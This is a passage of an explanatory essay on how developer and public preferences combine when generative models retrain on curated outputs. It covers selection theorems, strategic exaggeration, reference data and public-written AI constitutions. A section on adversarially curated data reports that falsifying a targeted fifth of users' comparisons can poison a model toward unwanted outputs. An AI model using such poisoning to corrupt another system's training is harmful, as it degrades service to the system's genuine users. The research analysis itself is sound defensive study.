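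The interpretation of this result depends on which description of the set-up is correct. According to the caption of the results figure, the developer wanted three to four words and the public wanted five to six. Four words is then the developer-approved length closest to the public's wishes, which fits the theorem. According to the main text, the developer wanted one to three words. Four words would then fully satisfy neither party and would look much more like the compromise M. The caption is more likely to be right, because the discussion of the results also gives the developer's range as three to four. As with the overlapping ranges, though, the average could hide a mixture of lengths.

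### The impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from their model. Whenever the two preferred sets differ, they prove, a retraining loop can't have all three of these properties:

- **Full coverage.** Outputs that only the developer ranks highest keep a lasting share, and so do outputs that only the public ranks highest.
- **Symmetric influence.** Swapping the two reward functions leaves the final result unchanged.
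- **Independence of the start.** Any two first models that can produce every output lead to the same final result.

Full coverage fails on its own in every case the paper's theorems describe. If the sets overlap, only outputs in the overlap survive. If the sets have nothing in common, only outputs from the developer's set survive. If one set lies inside the other, one party has no favourites of its own to preserve, so the condition fails by definition. The other two properties play no part in these failures, so the result isn't a three-way trade-off in which designers must decide what to give up, as the paper interprets it.

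In the combined-reward calculation, A and B both survive when $m$ is below 0.5, so full coverage is possible. Influence is always symmetric because swapping the reward functions doesn't change their sum. But A and B always keep their original ratio, so the final result depends on the first model. Here, coverage conflicts with independence from the first model. Coverage is also fragile because it requires an exact tie.

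The paper's abstract extends the impossibility to every recursive curation mechanism based on the Bradley–Terry model, which is too broad. If A and B were the only outputs, pools were large, and a fair coin decided who made each selection, each would settle at half the outputs from any starting mix that included both. Falahati and colleagues study this alternating selection in their other paper.

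According to another theorem in the paper, no asymmetric sequential mechanism can meet three requirements at once: the result is the same whichever party goes first, no change could help one party without hurting the other, and every starting model leads to the same result. Yet with large pools and a compromise rated at 0.8, the loop meets all three. M survives whichever party goes first, neither party can do better without the other doing worse, and any first model that sometimes produces M leads to it. The requirements conflict only when outputs tie for the highest combined reward, because the starting model then determines each one's share.

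### Can either side gain by lying?

Falahati and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is weakly dominant for both parties in their model. Whatever the other party does, a party that misrepresents its preferences never ends up better off than if it had been honest, as measured by its average true reward from the outputs that survive. Under the model's assumptions, users who know that their upvotes shape the next AI system therefore gain nothing by upvoting strategically.

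It follows from the result about who prevails that neither the developer nor the public has any reason to lie about its preferences. An honest developer always gets one of its favourite outcomes and can't improve on that. The public can't add anything to the developer's set of favourites, and by being honest it gets the best outcome in that set.

If the option with the highest combined reward wins, a party can gain by lying about its preferences. With $m$ at 0.8 and both parties honest, M survives and is worth 0.8 to the public. Suppose the public instead behaves as if all its rewards were five times as large. B's combined reward becomes 5, M's becomes 4.8 and A's stays at 1, so B survives and is worth 1 to the public. In practice, users who would honestly choose B over A about 73 per cent of the time would do so almost every time. The developer can respond by exaggerating just as much, which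 makes M win again. The outcome is then the same as when both were honest, but if either party stopped exaggerating, the other's preferred option would win.

Fickinger and colleagues find the same incentive in systems that learn from several people's demonstrations. Someone who wants to sway the system can exaggerate their likes or dislikes through their actions, and a computer can quickly work out the most effective exaggeration. They trace the problem to a 1978 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Roughly, a rule for turning people's stated preferences into an outcome can prevent anyone from ever gaining by lying only if it lets one person decide alone, allows only two possible outcomes, or chooses at random between rules like these. The published outcome of the alignment game fits the theorem, since the developer decides alone except when it is indifferent.

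Ruling out lies can greatly reduce the total benefit. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that if $k$ people give feedback and none can gain by lying, the worst-case total benefit is at most $1/k$ of what was possible. The three-output example comes close to this limit for two parties. When $m$ is nearly 1, the compromise gives the parties a total benefit of almost 2, while the published outcome gives them 1. The truthfulness theorem is less reassuring than it sounds, because honesty is safe only as long as the public has almost no influence.

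Kleine Buening and colleagues show that leaving room for lies can also do harm, since one strategic person can make an existing method that maximises total reward perform almost arbitrarily badly. In their example, the person strongly disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody. Their remedy is to estimate each person's reward separately and take the median, which one person can't move very far by exaggerating. This removes most of the incentive to lie, under restrictive assumptions about the available policies. It wouldn't help with only two parties, because the median of two numbers is normally their average, which either party can easily shift by exaggerating.

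Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning from choices that matter to the people who make them. They calculate that, in a vote among three people over three options, a voter who cares only about the result has a reason to lie under a third of their possible preferences. The share falls to a ninth if the voter also gets something directly from the option they vote for and values that as much as the result. By this reasoning, the choices in Midjourney's data should be fairly honest, because someone who enlarges a picture usually wants it. Upvotes are much easier to use strategically, because people give up nothing by upvoting insincerely.

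### When the parties disagree about facts

Developers and the public may also disagree about what will happen. A developer might believe that slow, detailed answers help patients follow medical advice, while patients disagree. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask how a machine should serve two parties, or principals, whose beliefs differ in this way. They look for Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs.

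If both principals have the same beliefs, the answer goes back to the economist John Harsanyi: the machine should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. The combined reward $\lambda r_D + r_P$ has this form. If their beliefs differ, fixed weights aren't good enough. The machine should instead choose the action that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o] + w_2\,P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o],$$

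where $o$ is what the machine has observed so far, $P_1(o)$ is the probability that principal 1 gave to those observations in advance, and $E_1[U_1 \mid o]$ is the utility principal 1 would now expect from the action. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, had already derived this rule alone. Each principal's priority rises or falls according to how well their beliefs predicted what the machine sees.

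Critch and Russell illustrate this with a cake. Alice and Bob each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and none from no cake. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, though neither cares about the colour. A robot that always splits the cake gives each of them 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, so both prefer this arrangement before the colour is known.

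Suppose their weights start equal and the cake is red. Alice's priority is now nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake scores $9 \times 30 = 270$, while splitting it scores $9 \times 20 + 1 \times 20 = 200$, so she gets all of it. If each had been only 60 per cent sure, the priorities would be 3 to 2, and splitting would score higher, 100 to 90. Small disagreements needn't lead to lopsided outcomes at once, but the shifts multiply with each event. If Alice gave each of ten independent events a 60 per cent chance, Bob gave each 40 per cent, and all ten happened, her priority would be about 58 times his.

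These shifts compound, as selection does in a retraining loop, but they depend on whose predictions are right. In the loop, a strict developer gains influence in every round whether or not it is right about anything. Under Critch and Russell's rule, a developer who was wrong about the slow answers would lose influence to the patients as the evidence came in. Both sides would then have a reason to accept a shared system even without a shared favourite, because each expects the evidence to favour it. Critch's main motive was to make joint ownership of powerful AI attractive enough that rival nations wouldn't race to build their own.

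The rule requires each principal to know what the other believes and still disagree, because otherwise they would do better to exchange information first. Critch and Russell point out that the principals, including the loser, must also still be willing to honour the contract once its implicit bets are settled. Bob can't take back a cake that Alice has eaten, but a developer who loses such a bet can usually retrain the model. The public can't do this, so it would need a regulator or a court to hold the developer to the agreement.

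## Can repeated training keep both sides' preferred outcomes?

Under sequential selection, both the developer and the public have to select every output, so an output that only one of them likes becomes rarer relative to any output that suits both. A developer can also build the training set so that only one of them selects each example. Falahati and colleagues study this arrangement, called alternating selection, in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. The developer makes each selection with probability $q$, and the public makes it with probability $1-q$. Whoever is selecting picks one output from a pool of the model's outputs by the same rule as before, and the next model trains on many such picks. For a large training set, this amounts to filling a share $q$ of it with the developer's picks and the rest with the public's.

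With large pools, one round changes an output's probability to

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_D(x)}}{Z_D} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_P(x)}}{Z_P}\right],$$

where $Z_D$ and $Z_P$ are the averages of $e^{r_D}$ and $e^{r_P}$ over everything the model currently produces. Sequential selection multiplies the two parties' weights, so a low one drags down a high one. Alternating selection averages them, so strong support from one side can be enough.

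The averages also protect favourites that have become rare. If the developer's favourite makes up only a small share of the output, the developer rates most of the output poorly and $Z_D$ is low. The few good outputs then get a very large weight whenever the developer selects, so their share recovers.

The developer who sells advertising by the minute wants the blood-test answer to come slowly. With large pools, sequential selection leaves only the slow answer. If a fair coin decides each selection, then under the formula the model ends up giving the slow answer 55 per cent of the time and the correct answer with a question for the doctor 45 per cent of the time. The public's average reward rises from 1 to 1.9, but each patient gets only one reply, so more than half still get the slow answer.

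### Leakage and the smaller side's share

Suppose output A gives the developer a reward of $R$ and the public nothing, and B does the reverse. A's share need not settle at $q$, because people don't always pick their favourite. With $R = 1$, a developer choosing between one A and one B picks B 27 per cent of the time. Falahati and colleagues call this leakage, because selections made under one side's preferences reinforce the outputs the other side prefers. They measure it by a factor $\kappa$, which in this example is $e^{-R}$, or 0.37 at $R = 1$ and 0.007 at $R = 5$.

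They prove that once everything outside the two favoured regions has died out, A's long-run share, if it settles at a value between 0 and 1, satisfies

$$\frac{q-\kappa}{1-\kappa} \;\le\; a_\infty \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa}.$$

With a fair coin, the share lies between 21 and 79 per cent at $R = 1$, and between 49.7 and 50.3 per cent at $R = 5$. As the preferences grow further apart, leakage shrinks towards zero and the share approaches $q$. A further proof shows that neither region can disappear if each side's share of the selections exceeds the leakage into the other side's region.

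For A and B alone, an independent calculation gives the exact share. Setting both outputs' growth to zero in the update formula yields

$$a_\infty = q - \frac{1-2q}{e^R-1}.$$

When $q$ is below one half, the correction always lowers A's share. If A makes 30 per cent of the selections, it ends up with 29.7 per cent of the output at $R = 5$, but only 6.7 per cent at $R = 1$. When $q$ is below $1/(1+e^R)$, which is 27 per cent at $R = 1$, the formula gives a negative number and A's share falls to zero. Falahati and colleagues' numerical checks show a similar but smaller reduction. A side with 10 per cent of the selections ended up with 9.0 per cent of the output when the two sides' favourites were 2 units apart, and 9.5 per cent when they were 6 apart.

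Small pools are much harder on the smaller side. If every selection is a choice between two outputs, a selection by the developer raises A's share by exactly as much as one by the public lowers it. With a fair coin, nothing moves on average. With any other coin, the side that chooses more often gains in every round until the other's favourite is gone. The same calculation for other pool sizes gives these long-run shares for a side that makes 30 per cent of the selections:

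| Outputs in each pool | Share at $R = 1$ | Share at $R = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 11% |
| 10 | 0% | 29% |
| Very many | 7% | 30% |

Selecting one output from a pool of $K$ can make it at most $K$ times as common, so a side that makes fewer than one in $K$ of the selections can't keep its favourite, however strong its preference. Midjourney users choose from four pictures, so a minority taste there would need more than a quarter of all the choices. Falahati and colleagues prove that finite pools behave more like infinite ones as they grow, and in one of their simulations the results stopped changing at about 256 outputs. People can't score that many drafts for every prompt, although software can.

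Alternating selection removes much of the advantage of a strict filter, which can let the developer win everything under sequential selection. Suppose the coin is fair, pools are large and the developer makes its filter five times as strict. If both sides started at $R = 1$, A's share rises from 50 to 79 per cent. If both started at $R = 5$, it rises only to 50.3 per cent, because the developer was already picking A almost every time and still makes only half the selections.

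### What happens to compromises and shared favourites?

The model described so far can produce only A and B. The theorem about long-run shares allows other outputs but assumes that their share falls in every round. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a compromise can break this assumption, and say it should then count as an additional region.

Another independent calculation shows when that happens. With large pools, each round of alternating selection raises the quantity

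$$G = Z_D^{\,q}\;Z_P^{\,1-q},$$

and the loop settles on the mix of outputs that makes $G$ as large as possible. The reason is that an output gains share exactly when producing slightly more of it would raise $G$.

Now add a compromise, M, that both sides rate at $mR$, and let the coin be fair. A half-and-half mixture of A and B gives both averages the value $(e^R+1)/2$, so $G$ has that value too. A model that produces only M has $G = e^{mR}$. M therefore displaces the mixture when

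$$e^{mR} > \frac{e^R+1}{2}.$$

$m$ has to exceed about 0.62 at $R = 1$ and about 0.86 at $R = 5$, and the threshold rises towards 1 as preferences become stronger. Under sequential selection, M needs only 0.5.

Alternating selection can therefore keep a mixture that both sides like less than the available compromise. At $R = 5$ and $m = 0.8$, the mixture gives each side an average reward of 2.5, while M would give each side 4, but M dies out. Selection depends on $e^r$, which rises steeply at high rewards, so an output that gives one side a very high reward and the other none can beat one that both like a good deal. This is a fault in some uses but not in others. If A and B are two political outlooks, people may want to hear both, and a model that always took the middle position would present neither. With medical answers, most people would presumably prefer the compromise.

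If both sides rank the same output highest, alternating selection still leads the model to produce only that output, but more slowly than sequential selection does. Such a model has the highest possible $Z_D$ and $Z_P$ at once, and any other output would lower at least one of them. In the earlier example with four equally common outputs, five rounds of sequential selection raised the shared favourite to 99 per cent, while five rounds of alternating selection with a fair coin raise it to 77 per cent. In the long run, the share of an output that only one side likes falls by about a third per round, compared with nearly two thirds under sequential selection. Alternating selection therefore doesn't preserve variety in general, only the two sides' favourites when they have none in common and no good enough compromise exists.

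### The bargaining theorem and its assumptions

Falahati and colleagues describe the final mixture as a fair bargain, an idea that comes from the mathematician John Nash. He proposed that two bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. A party's gain is how much better off it is than if the talks had failed. In the weighted version, each gain has an exponent that represents that party's bargaining power.

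For A and B, suppose failure means that the other side gets its way completely. If A has a share $\alpha$ of the output, the developer gains $\alpha R$ and the public gains $(1-\alpha)R$. With exponents $q$ and $1-q$, the product is

$$(\alpha R)^q\,\big((1-\alpha)R\big)^{1-q} = R\;\alpha^q(1-\alpha)^{1-q},$$

which is largest at $\alpha = q$. The loop reaches the same share when leakage vanishes, so its result is the weighted Nash solution. The size of the rewards doesn't matter, even if they differ between the two sides, because it only multiplies the whole expression by a constant.

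The proof compares only mixtures of the two sides' favourites, which leaves out any compromise. In the example with $R = 5$ and $m = 0.8$, a half-and-half mixture gives a product of gains of $2.5 \times 2.5 = 6.25$, while the compromise M gives $4 \times 4 = 16$. Nash's rule would therefore choose M if it were an option, but the loop keeps the mixture.

The theorem also bases each side's bargaining weight on how often it makes the selection. A developer that makes 90 per cent of the selections gets about 90 per cent of the output, and this still counts as a Nash solution, in which the developer has nine times the public's bargaining power. Falahati and colleagues say that $q$, which sets these shares, can represent the relative size of two user groups or a policy choice about influence. Population shares are at least a natural starting point for weighting two user groups, but there is no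 obvious equivalent for a developer and the public, and the developer runs the training.

### What the experiments found

The simplest experiment used points in a plane. One side preferred points near (2, 2) and the other preferred points near (8, 8), and each side's reward fell with the square of the distance from its target. Each selection came from a pool of 100 points, and the loop ran for 50 rounds. Alternating between the two rewards kept a cluster at each target, while selecting by one reward alone left a single cluster. Falahati and colleagues limited the model to two clusters from the tenth round on, so the test could show that both clusters could survive but not whether others would have appeared.

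With the targets closer together, at a distance of about 2, a single cluster in the middle replaced the two separate ones. This agrees fairly well with the calculation for compromises. If training is exact and choices follow the rewards directly, the outcome should be the midpoint up to a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, and by a distance of 2 there should be two clusters, each almost on its target. Real clusters have some width, which would make two nearby clusters harder to tell apart.

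The experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs is less encouraging for minorities. It used much the same set-up as the earlier run that favoured aeroplanes, but each side wanted a different class of image, as judged by a classifier, and the loop ran for 25 rounds. Falahati and colleagues measured variety by class entropy, which is 0 if all the images belong to the same class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. They measured quality by FID, a statistical comparison of generated and real images in which lower scores are better. The last column shows an independent calculation of what the entropy would be if each class's share exactly matched its side's share of the selections.

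| Who selects | FID | Class entropy | Entropy of the exact mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side only | 100.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Two sides, 10% and 90% | 90.1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Two sides, 20% and 80% | 85.3 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Two sides, 30% and 70% | 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Two sides, 40% and 60% | 80.2 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Two sides, equal | 77.6 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| Three sides, equal | 64.2 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
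| Four sides, equal | 44.5 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| Five sides, equal | 35.9 | 1.69 | 1.61 |

When the two sides made equal shares of the selections, the entropy was higher than that of an exact mixture, so some images from classes that neither side selected for were still present. When one side made only 30 per cent of the selections, its preferred images practically vanished. The measured entropy was 0.036 (0.04 in the table), against 0.61 for a true 30/70 mixture. If only two classes remained, an entropy of 0.036 would mean that one of them had about 99.4 per cent of the images.

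This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a share near $q$ only when leakage is small and pools are large. A modest difference in rewards or a small pool would be enough to cause such a collapse. But giving a minority 30 per cent of the selections does not guarantee it close to 30 per cent of the output. A developer who wanted to protect a minority would have to measure what the model produces and weight the coin in the group's favour, probably well beyond its share of the population. The figures are noisy, since entropy was higher at 20 per cent than at 30 per cent, but every split more lopsided than 40/60 fell far short.

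The steady improvement in FID also needs careful interpretation, because FID compares the generated images with a collection that covers all ten classes. A model that produces five classes therefore scores better than one that produces two, even if its individual images are no better. In a further run, Falahati and colleagues replaced the classifier with three published models that predict how much people will like an image. Selecting by one alone brought FID to between 60 and 72, selecting by two kept it at 52 to 58, and selecting by all three kept it near 44. Variety in how the images scored on a given model survived mainly when that model was used in the selection, and adding other models did little to preserve it.

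In a text version of the loop, a small GPT-2-style model trained for 20 rounds on outputs selected by two sides that wanted different word counts. The further apart the two targets were, the more varied the output lengths remained. Each side's reward fell by the same amount for every word above or below its target, so a text halfway between the targets is a compromise with $m = 0.5$, which is too weak to displace the mixture. The measured variety fits this, but it could come from either two clusters of lengths or one wide spread.

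The most realistic test used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, with one reward for helpfulness and another for safety. Over 30 rounds, selecting by helpfulness alone made the replies less safe, and selecting by safety alone made them less helpful. Alternating between the two rewards kept both helpfulness and safety competitive. It also kept the replies more varied, with about 60 per cent of their word pairs distinct, compared with 47 to 49 per cent under a single reward. This is good evidence that alternating helps in ordinary training, but it doesn't show what happens when the two rewards have no best outputs in common. Here they probably share some, because many replies are both helpful and safe.

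### Reference data as a floor

A second remedy works whoever does the selecting. In each round, the developer mixes in reference data, which come from a fixed source such as human writing. If they make up a share $\alpha$ of the training set, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,s_t(x),$$

where $s_t$ is the distribution of the selected outputs. This gives every output a floor. If B makes up half of the reference data and reference data make up a fifth of the training set, B can never fall below 10 per cent, as long as training is exact.

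Zhao and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the loop also converges to a single long-run result that doesn't depend on the first model. To see why, suppose two different models go through the same round. Each selection comes from a pool of $K$ outputs, so selecting can make the difference between the models at most $K$ times as large. Mixing in reference data then multiplies it by $1-\alpha$. If $K(1-\alpha)$ is below 1, the difference shrinks in every round, and both models end up in the same place. The condition is therefore

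$$\alpha > 1 - \frac{1}{K}.$$

Reference data must make up more than half of the training set for pairs, more than three quarters for pools of four, and more than 99 per cent for pools of 100. Whether the loop converges below these levels is an open question.

The condition is probably stricter than it needs to be. For infinitely large pools, Zhao and colleagues use a different method of proof. They find that any positive share of reference data is enough if the reference data include some of the highest-reward outputs, along with some technical conditions. It would be strange if a pool of 100 needed 99 per cent and an infinite pool almost nothing. They also give the long-run result for infinite pools explicitly:

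$$p_\infty(x) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,e^{r(x)}/c},$$

where $c$ is the long-run average of $e^r$. Suppose the developer makes every selection, the reference data are half A and half B, and they make up a fifth of the training set. B then keeps 15 per cent of the output at $R = 1$ and 10 per cent at $R = 5$. Without reference data, it would disappear.

Reference data also prevent tiny changes in the rewards from having a large effect on the loop's output. With pools of four and 80 per cent reference data, Zhao and colleagues' bound implies that changing every reward by up to 0.01 can shift at most 1 percentage point of the output, however long the loop runs. Their theorems cover people who share one underlying taste with random variation around it, which is a much milder disagreement than a conflict between two sides. But the argument about pools of $K$ doesn't depend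 on how people choose, so it also applies to alternating selection.

Zhang and colleagues show that, with enough real data, two models that train on each other's outputs also settle at a single stable point, though that point isn't necessarily good for users.

Reference data preserve whatever outputs they contain, including ones that neither side wants, and do nothing for a group that the source leaves out. Someone therefore has to decide what goes into them. Wei and colleagues calculate the cheapest reference data that keep certain kinds of output above a minimum. In a test on CIFAR-10, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 per cent of the images, although users began by preferring aeroplanes. Their method filled a third of the training set with reference data and put 24 per cent of those data into each of the four classes. After 20 rounds, all four classes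 were above 8 per cent. Evenly balanced reference data did not achieve this when they made up half of the training set. They did at 80 per cent, but cost about one and a half times as much as the tailored data.

The floor is less secure when a model learns its training data imperfectly. In a similar test on news stories with GPT-2, Wei and colleagues wanted world news to stay at 15 per cent. They knew the model reproduced only about 37.5 per cent of the share they aimed for, so they aimed for 40 per cent and got 14 per cent.

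### When preferences drift

If the public's taste moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the model's average output in each round, a single output can come to dominate both the model and the public's taste. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, the model and the public instead reach the same final state from any starting point.

At the level of choosiness used in the experiments, the proof's guarantee requires so much reference data that fewer than one training example in ten billion can be a selected output. The experiments suggest that far less reference data is enough. When the model trained only on selected images and users started out preferring aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent of its output in 20 rounds. When users started out preferring cats, cats took over instead. With 90 per cent reference data, the ten classes stayed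 close to equal whichever class users preferred at first. With 50 per cent, aeroplanes levelled off at about half.

These runs test the amplification of existing tastes better than they test drift, because with $\beta$ set at 0.01, people's tastes could move at most 18 per cent of the way to a new position in 20 rounds.

Drift matters more for alternating selection, which depends on the two sides continuing to disagree. Wei and colleagues sketch a version with several user groups, each with its own preferences, all seeing the same model. They leave open whether the groups' preferences would converge, but their equations imply that they would if all groups drifted at the same rate. Every group would move towards the same point, and the difference between any two groups would be multiplied by $1-\beta$ in each round, whatever the model produced. At $\beta = 0.01$ the difference halves in 69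 rounds, and at $\beta = 0.1$ in seven.

As the difference shrinks, leakage grows, and the smaller group's favourite is no longer protected. Reference data would keep that output in circulation, but they wouldn't keep the groups' preferences apart. The equations are crude because they leave out friends, family and other media, which also shape people's tastes and would slow or stop the convergence. But they show that a model could appear to satisfy everyone because it had reduced the disagreement it was supposed to represent.

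### When selections are dishonest

Some of the people who select may want to do harm. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that recruits people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If a share $\phi$ of the selections is malicious, the update formula is the same as for alternating selection, with $\phi$ in place of $1-q$. For large pools, it follows that the genuine users' average of $e^r$, written $\bar{w}$, changes in each round by

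$$\bar{w}_{t+1} - \bar{w}_t = (1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}_t} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,\tilde{w})}{\bar{\tilde{w}}_t},$$

where $w$ is $e^r$ for genuine users and $\tilde{w}$ is the same quantity for the malicious ones. The first term is never negative. The second is negative if the malicious users tend to favour what genuine users dislike, and it can outweigh the first. If the two groups' tastes are positively correlated, the model still improves for genuine users in every round.

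Wei and Zhang tested this on CIFAR-10 with users who ranked the classes in a fixed order. When they falsified a fifth of the users' comparisons at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of the favourite classes, though the results varied a lot between runs. When they chose which fifth to falsify to do the most damage, the model ended up producing mostly the classes users liked least. The damage was far greater than in the example with A and B, where a fifth of the selections could give the attackers' favourite at most about 20 per cent of the output. This is probably because a reward model learned from the falsified comparisons and then scored all the other images based on what it had learned.

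Mixing in real photographs pulled the model back towards the ordinary proportions of the ten classes, but not towards what users wanted. A floor would be expected to have this effect, because it limits how far an attack can go but does not restore the influence of the honest selections.

The developer could also look for unusual selections and discard them, but Wei and Zhang warn that this may remove the genuine preferences of minority groups. The problem is difficult because a malicious minority and a sincere one have the same effect in the formula, so the developer can't distinguish them from the selections alone. A larger pool helps a malicious minority keep its favourite as much as it helps a sincere one.

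## How far do developers' and the public's preferences overlap in practice?

The calculations about retraining treat both parties' rewards as known. For real systems, developers' preferences are partly visible because the large companies publish rules for how their models should behave. Researchers can ask members of the public to write their own rules, or to judge the same replies as the developers, and compare the results.

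### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by a method called Constitutional AI. The developer writes a list of principles, the constitution, and a grader model uses it to pick the better of two replies. These picks replace many of the human comparisons used in RLHF. Anthropic's employees put together Claude's first constitution. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco research group, asked 1,002 American adults to produce another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment in detail.

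The participants resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, though all had at least heard of generative AI. They used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and off-topic statements, 275 remained.

Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The organisers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

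$$\text{consensus}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group A}, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group B}, s).$$

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. Agreement of just over 85 per cent in both groups was enough, but unanimity in one group couldn't make up for 70 per cent in the other. The organisers chose the cut-off by going down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, and had no theoretical reason for it.

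Huang and colleagues found that the developer's and the public's constitutions share roughly 50 per cent of their concepts. Both oppose discrimination, misinformation and conspiracy theories. The public's constitution puts more weight on balanced, objective information and on serving people with disabilities, and it describes good behaviour more often than it forbids bad behaviour.

The half that doesn't overlap isn't necessarily conflict, since one side may accept a principle that appears only on the other's list. Anthropic, for example, would hardly object to a model that is easier for disabled people to use. The figure also leaves out disputes among the public. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, reports that the public's two opinion groups split over whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, so neither that statement nor its opposite was included.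 The figure therefore compares the company's principles only with the public views that nearly everybody shares.

The experimenters trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics differed by less than half a percentage point. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, most clearly on disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the scores differed by 22 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which means that one model would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. According to the paper's text, this result favours Anthropic's model, but the table labels the row "harmfulness", which would reverse it.

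Some differences in behaviour did match the differences in wording. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence, while Anthropic's model refused to answer. The public's model declined political opinion questions more often. But consulting a representative sample didn't remove the political lean, and both models' answers were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'.

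Two constitutions that shared about half their ideas produced models that raters could barely tell apart. The principles on which they differ may seldom matter in ordinary use, or training may have conveyed those principles only weakly. The experimenters had no direct measure of how well a model follows its constitution. They trained both models on the same prompts, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles were not relevant to those prompts. The comparison is also out of date, because Anthropic replaced the short constitution with a 79-page document in January 2026, as *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* recounts.

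### From principles to cases

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that most people will agree that an AI should be helpful or respect autonomy without ever having considered what that would involve. The political scientist Philip Converse described such "non-attitudes" among voters in 1964. One way to check for non-attitudes would be to word the same principle in two ways, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", and see whether people endorse both equally.

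OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the judgements of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, with the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. GPT-5 Thinking, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, then ranked the same replies by applying the Spec.

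On average, people agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Whether 80 per cent is a lot depends on how far the participants agreed with each other. Suppose it means that a person and the model made the same choice between two replies. At least three quite different situations would give the same figure:

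| Situation | Agreement with the model | Agreement between two participants |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice splits people 80 to 20, and the model always sides with the majority | 80% | 68% |
| People are unanimous on 60% of choices, where the model agrees with them, and evenly split on the rest | 80% | 80% |
| People are unanimous on every choice, and the model contradicts them on a fifth | 80% | 100% |

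In the first two situations, no single ranking could do better. In the third, the Spec would contradict a united public one time in five. The gaps cluster, which suggests that at least some of them are of the third kind, since the company would have no reason to propose changes if opinion were simply split.

The figure also depends on the model that did the ranking, which OpenAI had trained partly on human preference data. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have relied on what people tend to like, which would make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is. OpenAI acknowledges this problem.

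OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the participants' answers implied, but not others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news item by a software vendor, names two that the company did not adopt. Participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. They also supported erotica for consenting adults, which the company put off pending more research. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica after all. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people promptly attacked the decision, though these critics were a different part of the public from the one the survey had picked up.

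In the political case, someone may sensibly want a persuasive leaflet for their own campaign but not want every campaign to have a million personalised ones. Ranking replies can't resolve this conflict, because the participants judged each reply by itself and the harm comes from many replies together.

Participants in the same study also gave their reasons by rating criteria for each prompt, from −10 (a reply must avoid this) to 10 (a reply must do this), and many wrote criteria of their own. A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. The criteria often conflict. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Under one criterion, the reply should make a clear moral objection, while under another it should keep a neutral tone and not scold.

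Hitzig and colleagues distilled each set into up to four highly rated criteria that a single reply could satisfy together. The GPT-5 models they tested generally met about two of the four. This is compatible with the 80 per cent figure because survey respondents can choose only among the replies the company offers. A reply can be everyone's favourite among four candidates and still leave out half of what people would have asked for.

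Some unmet criteria reflect oversights rather than conflicts. One GPT-5 model refused to help a user adopt a child using forged papers, but lost a point for not recommending a specialist in Guatemalan adoption law, an addition no developer would object to. The study's criteria are most useful for separating such oversights from real disagreements, which a single percentage can't do.

### What people want from the industry

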